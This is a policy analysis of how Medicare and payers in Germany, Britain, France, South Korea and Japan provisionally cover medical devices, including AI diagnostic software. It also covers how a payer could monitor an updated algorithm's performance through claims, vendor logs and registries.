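Manufacturers have long complained about the gap between FDA authorisation and Medicare coverage. The first Trump administration tried to close it for devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation, through a rule that would have given them automatic Medicare coverage for up to four years (Cho and Miller 2025, *Crossing the Valley of Death*). CMS repealed the rule in 2021. Automatic coverage would have been fast, but it would have given up the main advantage of CED, which makes payment depend on collecting evidence.

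The replacement, Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies (TCET), took effect in August 2024. CMS (2024) built it on CED to speed up national determinations for certain breakthrough devices. CMS staff would talk to the maker and the FDA earlier than usual, and the agency expected to accept up to five devices a year.

CMS has now paused TCET for new candidates in favor of another pathway, Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device coverage (RAPID). CMS and the FDA announced it in April 2026, and CMS published the details in August, with comments due by 13 October. According to ACR's *Section-by-Section Summary of CMS Notice with Comment Period* (2026), a device must meet these conditions:

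- It has breakthrough designation. A high-risk device must be seeking premarket approval. A moderate-risk device must be seeking a De Novo authorisation and be part of an FDA advisory programme for new products.
- Its maker joins before applying to the FDA for permission to run the main trial.
- The FDA and CMS agree on what the trial will measure, including health outcomes that matter to Medicare patients.
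- The trial enrols Medicare patients.
- The device fits a benefit category, Medicare can pay for it separately, and no national determination already governs it.

If the trial shows the agreed improvement, CMS would publish a proposed national determination on the day the FDA authorises the device. It aims to finish about 60 days later for moderate-risk devices and 90 days later for high-risk ones, compared with the usual nine to twelve months. If gaps in the evidence remain, CMS can impose CED and try to combine the CED study with any study the FDA requires once the device is on sale. The maker can withdraw before CMS publishes the proposal, for instance if the data are insufficient or it prefers local coverage.

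RAPID builds the payer's questions into the trial's design, which is cheaper than discovering a gap in the evidence after the device is on sale. But makers' ability to withdraw weakens it as a safeguard, because a maker with disappointing results can avoid a national refusal and seek payment from the local contractors, who would then have to judge the same evidence.

The pathway could also slow the review of older decisions. CMS proposes to put RAPID devices ahead of others on its waiting list when it can't handle them all. ACR notes that requests for reconsideration could face more competition for the agency's staff. These include requests that would settle existing CED conditions.

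### Why most AI software would not qualify

Nearly all the AI devices on the FDA's list came to market through 510(k) clearance, a route RAPID doesn't accept, even for devices with Breakthrough designation. EchoGo Heart Failure had that designation, but a similar 510(k) product today would be ineligible.

The timing rule is just as restrictive. RAPID excludes devices that are already on sale or already in the kind of trial it covers, which rules out every product now on the FDA's list. A new AI product could qualify only if its maker planned a trial with CMS from the start. Most makers of AI software don't plan such a trial, because the FDA often clears their products based on tests with stored scans.

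The ACR thinks breakthrough imaging AI products could be strong candidates for this coverage. It also recognises that makers would find it difficult to qualify, because they would have to show better clinical outcomes, not just better diagnostic performance. Even the pivotal trial of LumineticsCore measured only accuracy.

The requirement for separate payment excludes some of the AI for which outcome trials are most feasible. For example, Medicare includes mammography software like the program in the MASAI trial in the mammogram fee. RAPID would therefore not cover a new mammography program even if a company ran an equally good trial of it in Americans over 65.

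### TEMPO

The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot takes almost the opposite approach. It is for digital devices used in ACCESS, Medicare's outcome-based payment programme for chronic conditions. The FDA relaxes enforcement of some device requirements for selected makers, who collect data on how their devices perform in use.

RAPID requires the maker to produce strong evidence before sale in return for quick coverage. Under TEMPO, patients may use a device before its maker has met all the usual requirements, so their safety depends more on the data and on how quickly the FDA acts on it. ACCESS adds a financial check by withholding part of the fee. But ACCESS pays for managing conditions such as high blood pressure, so TEMPO offers little to a company selling a one-off diagnostic test such as plaque analysis.

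### AI diagnostic tools and CED so far

Medicare does not appear to have covered any AI diagnostic tool under CED. GAO lists all 53 national coverage analyses that CMS finished between October 2012 and February 2025, and none is for AI software. Medicare has applied CED to diagnostic tests including PET scans for cancer and dementia and MRI for people with heart implants. RAPID is unlikely to change this soon, because a maker that joined in 2026 would still have to run its trial and get FDA authorisation.

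The main reason is probably that CED requires a national determination, and makers of AI tools have little incentive to request one. For example, Medicare's contractors already pay for AI plaque analysis across the country. If CMS reviewed the software nationally and imposed CED, hospitals outside the study would lose payment for it. CMS could open a review itself, but it has few staff to spare and prioritizes requests that widen access.

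If CMS chose to act, a study of plaque analysis might not need a new registry. The billing code identifies patients who had the analysis, and later claims would show many of their heart attacks, stents and further tests. CMS has accepted claims-based studies before. Researchers would still need a fair comparison group, and hospitals would have to report what the software found and which version produced the result, because claims include neither.

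## Provisional payment in Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Japan

Medicare's coverage with evidence development has no firm end date, and disappointing study results have not led CMS to refuse a service nationwide. Several other countries use provisional listing, in which a payer covers a product for a limited time while its maker gathers the remaining evidence. The payer is supposed to stop paying if that evidence is inadequate or never delivered.

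Germany has used provisional listing since 2020 and had removed 16 products by the end of 2025. Most of the products are apps that patients use themselves to treat or manage conditions such as depression, obesity or back pain, so Germany's experience applies only indirectly to diagnostic AI. Researchers testing a therapy app can ask patients about their symptoms after three months, while a trial of cancer screening software may need years of follow-up.

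### How an app gets onto the German list

Germany's statutory health insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, pay for digital health applications (DiGA) listed in an official directory. A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe one, or a patient with the relevant diagnosis can ask the insurer for it directly.

The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) keeps the directory. According to the insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the institute has three months to check an app's data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and whether the app has a "positive care effect". The effect can be a medical benefit, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in how care works that matters to patients, such as help following a treatment.

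An app in a low risk class can enter the directory on trial before its maker has proved this effect. The maker then has 12 months, or at most 24, to supply the proof. If it doesn't, the institute should remove the app. Apps in the higher risk class IIb need the proof from the start.

| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Permanent after a trial listing | 34 |
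| Still on trial | 10 |
| Struck off | 16 |
| Total admitted since 2020 | 74 |

Of the 50 trial listings that had ended, about two thirds led to a permanent listing. One in five of the apps that passed kept only part of its original scope. Seven apps were removed in 2025, the most in any year, and six of them had been on trial for more than 12 months.

The entry review probably stops more products than the trial period does. Germany's health ministry counted over 200 makers that had applied since 2020, but only 56 apps in the directory in December 2024.

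The apps that pass have stronger evidence behind them than most AI devices. Every permanently listed app has been tested in a randomised trial, according to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from the makers' association, SVDGV. But Peter Kolominsky-Rabas, co-author of a review of the apps, told the science news service idw that if the results can't be generalised to everyday care, the measured effectiveness is in serious doubt.

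The German rule puts the burden of proof on the maker, so an unclear result counts against the app. A removed app may still be useful, since a trial can miss a real effect if too few people take part.

### What insurers pay while they wait

The maker sets the price for the first year. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but GKV-Spitzenverband cannot negotiate it until the trial listing ends. Insurers therefore keep paying the maker's price and claim back the difference later.

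The 40 apps with a settled price by the end of 2025 cost an average of €227 for three months' use, compared with €552 before their prices were settled. On those averages, an insurer overpays by €325 per prescription in the first year and can't recover it. For prescriptions from the thirteenth month on, it can reclaim the €325 once the parties agree a price. If the institute strikes the app off, the price from the thirteenth month is usually zero, so the maker owes the full €552.

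Insurers calculated that they had paid €56 million above the average negotiated price in apps' first years and another €63 million in their second years. They cannot recover almost €8 million in first-year payments for apps that later failed. They may also lose more than €25 million in refunds owed on failed apps if the makers cannot pay. Nine makers had reported insolvency by the end of 2025.

If insurers received none of those refunds, the failed apps would have cost them about €33 million, or 8% of the roughly €400 million they had spent on all the apps. That may be an acceptable cost of finding out which apps work. The excess payments for successful apps are harder to defend as a cost of gathering evidence, because makers of apps with proof from the start can also set their own prices for the first year.

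The migraine app sinCephalea shows how removal can fail. It entered the directory in October 2022 at a price of €690. The institute removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of a positive care effect, but a court ordered it reinstated while the maker challenged the decision. Insolvency proceedings against the maker began in February 2025, and insurers kept paying. The app was permanently removed in January 2026 after a higher court's decision. Insurers may be owed more than €10 million for this app alone and do not expect to recover it.

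Price caps limit the cost of some apps, but they are based on the makers' own prices. From April 2026 the cap for mental health apps was €599.40 for 90 days, well over twice the average negotiated price for all apps. An app whose main function relies on AI can be exempt. The makers' association, SVDGV, explains in its *Stellungnahme des Spitzenverbands Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung e.V* (2026) that the AI must make a demonstrable special contribution to the quality of care, and that only seven apps of any kind had received an exemption.

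The GKV-Spitzenverband wants negotiated prices from the first day and an end to trial listings. One group of insurers, the AOK, repeated both demands in August 2026, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ruf nach neuen Regeln für Finanzierung digitaler Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026). The device makers' association BVMed called the insurers' analysis one-sided and wanted to discuss whether the requirements for makers were too high or too unclear. The SVDGV argues that nine insolvencies among 74 apps, a rate of about 12%, do not suggest an industry with excessive profits.

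The two demands can be separated. An agreed interim price would remove much of the overpayment while still letting patients use an app during its trial. Insurers could also withhold part of the fee until the results arrive, as CMS does in its ACCESS programme, so they would not have to recover money from a company that had already spent it.

### Germany's new duty to measure results

A trial listing tests an app once, but since February 2026 Germany has also required makers to report results from ordinary use. A 2024 law ties part of the price to these results starting in 2026. That part is at least 20%, according to the diagnostics industry association VDGH (2026). At the average negotiated price of €227, 20% is about €45 per prescription.

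The detailed rules appear in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026). Only makers of permanently listed apps have to report. They collect the data every quarter and send it to BfArM twice a year:

| Measure | How makers collect it | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Average minutes and sessions per week | 15 April 2027 |
| Dropout | Share of patients who stop early, and when | 15 April 2027 |
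| Satisfaction | One survey halfway through the period of use | 15 April 2028 |
| Health | One survey at the end of the period of use | 15 April 2028 |

For an app meant for 90 days or more, three weeks without use counts as dropping out, even if the patient later returns. From 2028, makers must also use validated questionnaires specific to the patient's condition at the start and end, where suitable ones exist. Makers that earned their listing only through improvements in the process of care don't have to report on health. The institute checks the usage data for plausibility and publishes the main results once a maker has reported usage for at least 200 patients in a quarter.

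Insurers and makers disagree about prices, but both oppose this system. They complained about the bureaucracy in a joint letter to the health minister, GKV-Spitzenverband and SVDGV's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 33a SGB V* (2025). GKV-Spitzenverband adds that price agreements had to include a results-based part from January 2026, more than a year before the first data were due. The German Society for Internal Medicine (DGIM), however, supports collecting such data as evidence from everyday care and for transparency, according to its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, DGIM's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2025).

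VDGH objects that letting patients decline the surveys skews the results. This is a serious problem for the health measure, because people who finish a course and feel better may be more willing to answer. The rules require the maker to report what share of users took part and to include dropouts' answers, so readers will at least see how incomplete the data are. Asking about health at the start and end will be better than a single survey, but without a comparison group the institute still can't tell how much the app contributed.

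The usage data don't have this weakness, since the app can record them for everyone. They could show that most patients abandon an app within weeks, which a payer would want to know. The equivalent data for a diagnostic program would be how many scans it analysed and how often doctors opened the results, but these wouldn't show how often the program was wrong.

German hospitals generally can't use the app scheme to get paid for AI that reads scans. Lobig and colleagues describe two other routes. One is a temporary add-on payment for new methods used on inpatients. The other is a listing in the outpatient fee catalogue after an assessment by the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what statutory insurance covers. Makers can't apply for either route themselves and depend on hospitals or medical associations to do so.

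### Britain's two verdicts on X-ray software

Early value assessment, which NICE introduced in 2022, is a quick review of promising technology that still lacks the evidence for a full recommendation. NICE can let the NHS use a product while its maker gathers more evidence, or limit its use to research. Early value assessment works more as provisional permission than as payment, because NICE does not pay for the product or set its price, and local NHS bodies normally have to fund it.

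In September 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decided there was not enough evidence to recommend AI for finding suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays requested by GPs. It wanted studies of how accurately clinicians read these X-rays with and without the software, and of how the software affects CT referrals and time to diagnosis. Hospitals already using such software could continue if they evaluated it. NICE has since renumbered the guidance, but the recommendations are unchanged.

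NICE was more favorable to software that looks for broken bones. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (January 2025) allowed urgent care centres to use four programs for two years: BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and TechCare Alert. It restricted a fifth, qMSK, to research, because no study had compared clinicians' readings with and without it.

The committee had 16 studies of the other four programs. Clinicians typically found more fractures with AI and raised no more false alarms.

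| Program | Readers in the study | Fractures found without AI | Fractures found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Emergency doctors | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | Emergency care staff | 74% | 83% |
| Rayvolve | Emergency care staff | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% |

None of these studies took place in British urgent care, and most used stored X-rays. The readers judged the images without seeing the patient or the medical notes, and clinical experts told the committee that unaided staff normally do better than these figures suggest, so the true gain may be smaller. In some studies, researchers had used the software's output to help decide which patients really had a fracture.

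NICE accepted this evidence partly because mistakes would probably be caught before long. A doctor or nurse in urgent care still makes the first decision, and a radiologist or specially trained radiographer later writes the definitive report. That report can take days or weeks, and the software is meant to reduce the harm done in the meantime. This reasoning would not apply to a program that replaced the final reading.

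In an economic model, three of the programs appeared worthwhile at the NHS's usual threshold of £20,000 per year of life in full health, but in most cases the uncertainty ranges included zero benefit. Rayvolve appeared worse than unaided reading. Its maker replied that the study behind that result had tested an outdated version, and the committee accepted that the program might still be good value, given a more favorable study.

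Some companies did not supply a price, so the model assumed £1 per scan. At that price, a centre that took 40,000 X-rays a year would pay £40,000 in annual fees. Experts said that setting up the software could cost a hospital between £1,200 and £120,000, or up to three times that centre's annual fees. NICE advised hospitals negotiating the length of a contract to bear in mind that its recommendation may change.

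The companies must confirm that agreements to collect the evidence are in place and contact NICE every year. NICE may withdraw its guidance if they don't. After two years they should submit data on several questions, including:

- how accurately urgent care staff find fractures with and without the software
- whether it changes treatment or referrals to fracture clinics
- how often the software fails, and why
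- whether staff who use it overlook other conditions on the X-ray
- how well it works in different groups of patients

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* suggests how to fill these gaps but is not a study protocol. Companies could therefore return with studies that are hard to compare, although the committee said head-to-head studies of the programs would be useful. The plan also doesn't pay hospital staff to collect the data, and one expert warned that monitoring would depend on those staff.

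NICE has renumbered this guidance too, without changing the recommendations (NICE, 2025). In a consultation draft, NICE proposed the same kind of provisional use for four programs that look for spinal fractures on scans taken for other reasons.

### France's single year

France's early payment scheme for digital devices, known as PECAN (*prise en charge anticipée numérique*), began in 2023. It originally covered therapeutic software and tools for monitoring patients remotely, so a program that only helps a radiologist read a scan would not qualify. The maker needs early data suggesting a clinical benefit or better organisation of care, and ongoing studies that could confirm it. An expert committee at the national health authority, HAS, advises on whether the product meets these requirements.

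The payment lasts one year and can't be renewed. The maker has to apply for ordinary reimbursement within six months for therapeutic software and nine months for remote monitoring. The state sets a flat price. For therapeutic software it was €435 for a patient's first three months and about €38 a month after that, a total of €780 for a full year.

The French scheme avoids two of Germany's difficulties, since makers can't choose their own price and the payment ends on a known date. But the payment lasts only a year, and many German apps needed more than 12 months on trial. The scheme therefore best suits a company whose main study is almost finished. A company that is just starting to recruit patients would probably run out of time, even if its product worked.

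### South Korea's temporary entry for AI devices

South Korea's scheme is more relevant to diagnostic AI because it admits software that analyses medical images. Since late 2022 the authorities have combined the device regulator's review with checks by the health insurance and technology assessment agencies. If they designate a device as innovative, hospitals can use it for about three years before it has the evidence for a full assessment. One of the first devices they designated was a program from the company JLK that classifies strokes on brain scans.

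Under terms the health ministry set in 2023, the maker could choose a temporary insurance listing or have hospitals charge patients directly. The insured fee for AI analysis of a CT or MRI scan was about 1,800 won, a little over a dollar, and the patient paid 90% of it. Hospitals that charged patients directly could ask for at least ten times as much, up to a ceiling.

The low fee limits the insurer's losses on a tool that doesn't work. It also gives the insurer little influence, because withdrawing its share of about 180 won would hardly affect a hospital's decision. The more important sanction is the loss of permission to charge patients when the temporary period ends. Until then, patients pay most of the cost of a tool whose benefit is uncertain, and those who pay directly have no insurer to judge it for them.

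The maker is expected to gather evidence during this period for the technology assessment that determines lasting coverage. Hospitals began charging under these terms around the start of 2024, so the first three-year periods should end in about 2027.

### Japan's payment for colonoscopy AI

Japan's payment for AI in colonoscopy came after the evidence and has no end date of its own, so it is not provisional in the same sense. In February 2024 the public insurance system announced an additional payment for software that detects polyps during the examination. Misawa, Kudo and Mori (2024), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Practice in Japan*, describe the decision, which concerned a program called EndoBRAIN-EYE. They knew of no earlier insurance payment anywhere for AI in colonoscopy. Misawa and Kudo receive fees from the companies that make and sell the EndoBRAIN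 products.

The extra payment was 60 points on the national fee schedule, or ¥600 (about $4). Hospitals can claim it when they remove a polyp, not for every colonoscopy in which the software runs. This keeps spending down, but it also rewards the removal of small, harmless growths.

Misawa and colleagues write that getting insurance payment for a device in Japan is harder than getting regulatory approval. The maker needs approval first, then strong evidence that the device is clinically effective and worth its cost. A medical society's recommendation can help, and political decisions can matter too. More than 20 randomised trials have shown that AI detection software for colonoscopy raises the share of procedures in which doctors find an adenoma.

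That is more trials than most AI tools have, but they don't show whether the software reduces colorectal cancer, which is the main question. Misawa and colleagues raise it, and also ask whether extra polyp removals and follow-up examinations add to the burden on the health system. They note that there were not yet any clinical guidelines on using AI in colonoscopy. They want research to continue after a product is in use, even if it leads hospitals to abandon the product. The payment sets no deadline for the maker to answer these questions.

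### Comparing the five schemes

The table covers German apps, French therapeutic software, the fracture programs in Britain, South Korean AI for CT and MRI, and Japanese colonoscopy software.

| Country | Entry test | Length | Evidence due at the end | Price meanwhile | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Safety and quality checks; benefit still unproven | 12 months, up to 24 | Proof of a positive care effect | Set by the maker in the first year, then adjusted retroactively | 34 made permanent, 16 struck off, 10 on trial at the end of 2025 |
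| France | Early data suggesting benefit, with studies under way | One year, not renewable | Full application during the year | Flat rate, up to €780 per patient per year | Payment lapses without a permanent listing |
| Britain | Likely benefit and low clinical risk | Two years | Accuracy, treatment changes, failures and costs in NHS use | Negotiated by hospitals; NICE assumed £1 per scan | Four programs in use; review to follow |
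| South Korea | Designation as an innovative device | About three years | Data for a full technology assessment | About 1,800 won if insured, more if patients pay directly | First periods end in about 2027 |
| Japan | Evidence of clinical and cost effectiveness | No fixed end | None specific to the payment | ¥600 when doctors remove a polyp | In the fee schedule since 2024 |

### Which schemes have ended payment

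Germany has the clearest record of ending payment for products whose evidence fell short. Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026) reports that just over 20% of all listed apps have lost coverage, which is similar to the insurers' count. None of the 16 removals involved software that reads medical scans, but they show that a payer can admit a product early and remove it later.

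The rule probably works because apps are removed by default if evidence is missing. A public body has to act by a date known in advance, and it doesn't have to prove the app ineffective. CMS has no such deadline. The German institute also deals with one app and one maker at a time. Medicare's billing code for AI plaque analysis covers several companies' programs, so a poor result for one would not automatically end payment for it.

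A deadline for diagnostic AI would have to allow for slower results. The two years in the British fracture assessment may be enough, because a missed fracture is usually discovered within weeks. Two years would be too short for the chest X-ray software if NICE wanted to know whether patients with lung cancer lived longer. The deadline would then have to apply to an earlier measure, such as the cancer's stage at diagnosis.

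As written, France's rule is at least as strict as Germany's, since payment ends after a year whatever the reason for the delay. Japan's government revises the fee schedule every two years and could decide then to reduce or remove the colonoscopy payment, but neither would happen automatically. If NICE withdrew its support for a fracture program, a hospital might still owe the maker for the rest of its contract.

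The two-year evidence period for the fracture programs ends in January 2027. NICE will then have to decide whether the companies have collected the evidence it asked for, and whether the NHS should stop using any of the four programs.

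## Monitoring a changing algorithm through insurance coverage

NICE will judge the four fracture programs on two years of evidence. If it recommends them, their makers will go on updating the software, and hospitals will buy new X-ray machines and hire new staff. A payer that wanted to know in 2030 whether the programs still worked would have to keep measuring their performance.

Medicare's coverage with evidence development (CED) usually involves a single, time-limited study of whether a service helps patients. Continuing surveillance repeatedly checks whether the tool still performs as well as it did when the payer agreed to cover it. Surveillance needs no control group, because the payer compares the tool with a standard set in advance. That comparison can't show whether the tool helps patients, so surveillance is worth paying for only if earlier trials gave good reason to think that finding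 the disease helps them.

### Evidence of drift

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data, and that these tests can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Rick Abramson, who directs digital health at the FDA's device centre, said at the event recorded in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026) that clinical AI tools often "behave very differently in the post-market setting".

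In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI program on three years of mammograms from a British screening service. The share of women it would have recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, although neither the program nor the women had changed.

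A hospital's mix of patients can change suddenly too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who set off the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The rise was a good reason to check the model's accuracy, though it doesn't prove that accuracy had fallen, since the patients may have been sicker.

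### What recalls reveal

Recalls are the main public record of AI devices that went wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which the American Hospital Association summarised, traced 182 recalls to 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. By November 2024, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

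Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so a maker that fixes a fault through a routine update may never appear in the figures.

Ren and colleagues found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. They also searched American reports of device problems and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search by product name may have missed some reports, but a payer relying on these databases would have had no warning of problems with those 22 devices.

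Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problem was how people used the device (12 devices), followed by faults in running the software (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). A payer that monitored only the algorithm would miss problems with how people use the device. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to change its reporting system to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms and patients who differ from those in the training data, according to 24x7 Magazine.

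### Updates the FDA has approved in advance

Normally, a maker needs new FDA permission before it makes a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets it get that permission in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- a list of the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the model on new data or supporting another brand of scanner
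- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan without another submission. The maker should test each new version against both the original and the previous one, and should not release it if it fails the preset criteria. An update that departs from the plan can put the device in breach of the law. The FDA published the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

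*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan. Fibresolve, an earlier device that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, also has one. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve that had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The plan also called for checks that the new version was no worse in subgroups of patients.

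These plans address part of a payer's concern about updates, but surveillance is still needed because the maker runs the tests itself, before release, on data it gathered. The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they introduce updates, but its guidance is not binding. The maker keeps the test records in its own quality system, and a payer would have to ask for them.

Plans can also let the software adapt to each hospital, so that it differs from one to the next. The FDA is willing to consider automatic and even continuous updates. A payer would then have trouble telling which patients had the same test.

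### The FDA's position on performance in use

The FDA has not settled how makers should measure a device's performance once it is on sale. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting drift. Later that year, the agency asked the public what should trigger a closer look at a device and how to respond when performance falls. It said the request was not a policy proposal.

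The same disclaimer accompanies FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the August 2026 discussion paper on software built on models that generate text or images. Its options for monitoring include repeating tests against set thresholds, having clinicians review samples of output and looking for drift in the data (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points to a gap in the existing quality rules, which tie checks after release to changes in a device's design, although drift can occur when the design stays the same.

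Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for strong monitoring afterwards. If the FDA did this, payers would face requests to cover tools with less evidence and would depend more on monitoring that nobody has yet designed.

### What to measure and who should collect it

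A payer covering a program that reads screening mammograms would first have to choose a main performance measure and a minimum level for it. Sensitivity is a natural choice because a missed cancer does the most harm. The payer would also want to know the false alarm rate, the share of scans the program fails to process, and how often radiologists overrule it.

No single source holds all of this.

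| Source | What it can show | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Later tests, diagnoses and treatment at any hospital, while the patient keeps the same insurer | The program's result, name and version |
| Hospital records | The radiologist's report and the biopsy result | Care that the patient got elsewhere |
| Vendor logs | Every result, with its date and software version, and every failure | Whether the patient had cancer |
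| Registry | Comparable records from many hospitals | Hospitals that don't take part |

The maker's log is the only complete record of what the program reported. If a radiologist spots a cancer that the program missed, the claims will show a cancer found at screening, with no sign of the miss. That may be good enough for a payer interested only in how the radiologist and program perform together. But if the program gets worse and radiologists catch what it misses, the decline could go unnoticed in the claims for months.

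An independent registry would be the best place to join these records. The maker would send its logs, hospitals would send their biopsy results, and the payer would send its claims. The maker should not calculate the algorithm's sensitivity itself, because its income depends on the result.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry for imaging AI, Assess-AI, which compares programs' results with radiologists' reports. A growing number of disagreements is a useful early warning, but the comparison can't establish sensitivity, because the program and the radiologist may miss the same cancer. The college's National Mammography Database collects results from breast screening, so much of the structure for this example exists. Someone would still have to link the two kinds of record and follow the women with negative results.

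### Establishing who had cancer

After a positive result, a woman usually has more scans or a biopsy, which show within weeks whether she has cancer. After a negative result, the payer has to wait, usually one or two years, to see whether doctors diagnose an interval cancer. Claims are well suited to tracking this because they include her care at other hospitals.

Diagnosis codes in insurance claims are not reliable enough by themselves. *Optimizing Use of Real‐World Data in Regulatory Decision Making for Medical Devices* warns that claims are more likely than doctors' notes to misclassify patients, and recommends checking the codes against medical charts.

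Even a low rate of coding errors can distort the program's measured sensitivity. Suppose 50,600 women are screened and 253 have cancer, of whom the program flags 228 and misses 25. If it flags 5% of all scans, about 48,000 women have a negative result. A coding error that gives one in 2,000 of these women a false cancer diagnosis would add 24 apparent misses, and sensitivity would look like 82% instead of 90%. Hospitals could correct this by checking the records of only the 49 women who had a negative result and a recorded cancer diagnosis.

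Follow-up also fails when people change insurers. *Data sources and applied methods for paclitaxel safety signal discernment*, a paper on monitoring coated devices used in blocked arteries, notes that claims databases may miss even deaths after such a change. Medicare can follow people for longer than private insurers can because most people stay on it for life, but those who move into a private Medicare Advantage plan generate different records.

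### Recording the product and version

American claims do not normally show which AI product a hospital used. A CPT code identifies the procedure, not the device, as the paclitaxel paper points out, and Medicare's proposed "O1" label would not name the program either. *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* found a similar problem in South Korea, where researchers could not tell from billing codes which catheter a patient had.

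A payer could tell one release of an algorithm from the next by its unique device identifier, a code that the FDA requires on most device labels. Under the 2024 guidance, a new version or model needs a new identifier. Small patches may not count as new versions, so a payer should also ask for the software's own version number.

People have been trying to get identifiers onto claims for years. Brennan (2017), in *Sen. Warren*, reported that CMS could not tell from its claims which implants had failed early or been recalled. X12, which sets American claims standards, says its newer standards can carry the identifier. Hospitals will also have to report identifiers under a measure in CMS's hospital rule for fiscal year 2027. However, the measure's title refers to implants, according to WEDI, a health data industry group. The measure apparently would not cover software.

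Electronic claim attachments may give payers another way to monitor the program. A rule in the Federal Register gives the health care industry until 26 May 2028 to adopt standard attachments. CMS chose formats that can carry clinical data, so a hospital could in principle attach the program's result and version number to the claim. Until then, a payer would have to match claims to vendor logs by patient and date.

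Monitoring is also harder when medical software is built on another company's general-purpose model, because that company can update the model. A device maker that doesn't know the model has changed can't record the change for a payer. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would let device makers detect such updates.

### How many patients it takes

Suppose the program had a sensitivity of 90% when the payer agreed to cover it, and the payer wants to know if it falls to 85%. The payer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The standard formula for the number of women with cancer is:

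n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 253 cancers. Sensitivity is estimated only from women who have cancer, so at 5 cancers per 1,000 screens the payer needs about 50,600 screens.

| | One hospital | One product used by many hospitals | A large payer |
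|---|---|---|---|
| Screens per year | 10,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Time to screen 50,600 women | 5 years | 3 months | Under 3 weeks |
| Time to a result, with 1 year of follow-up | 6 years | 15 months | Just over 1 year |
| Time to a result, with 2 years of follow-up | 7 years | 27 months | Just over 2 years |
| Cancers per version, with quarterly updates | 12 or 13 | 250 | 1,250 |

The best argument for giving payers a part in monitoring is that they can detect smaller drops in an algorithm's sensitivity than a single hospital can. A hospital that sees 12 cancers while each version is in use would reliably notice only a drop to below 60%, while a large payer could detect a drop of five percentage points from a few weeks of screening.

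The last column assumes that every woman had the same program, which is unlikely in a country with several competing products, so the middle column is more realistic. Sensitivity in a particular group takes longer to measure. For a group that makes up a tenth of the women screened, even the large payer would need about six months of screening.

The calculation also assumes that the original 90% is known exactly. If the payer has to estimate that figure from an earlier version's results, it needs about 540 cancers for each version, or 108,000 screens.

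### What quarterly updates do to the result

Follow-up is the larger problem for a payer. Suppose the maker releases a version on 1 January 2027 and replaces it every three months. The large payer has screened enough women by late January, but it needs a year of follow-up to count the cancers the program missed. By then, in late January 2028, hospitals are already using the fifth version. If the payer needs two years of follow-up, they will be using the ninth.

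The payer could pool data from several versions, but the average might hide a bad one. Suppose three versions have a sensitivity of 90% and the fourth has 80%. The average for the year is 87.5%, and the payer would need about 950 cancers to distinguish that from 90%. If the records showed which version was used for each screen, 69 cancers from the fourth would be enough. For the product with 200,000 screens a year, it would take most of a year to reach 950 cancers and less than four weeks to reach 69.

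Outcome data can therefore show that a product line is getting worse or that the maker's tests before release are unreliable, but they will usually arrive too late to protect patients from a particular faulty version. To protect those patients, a payer needs two quicker checks.

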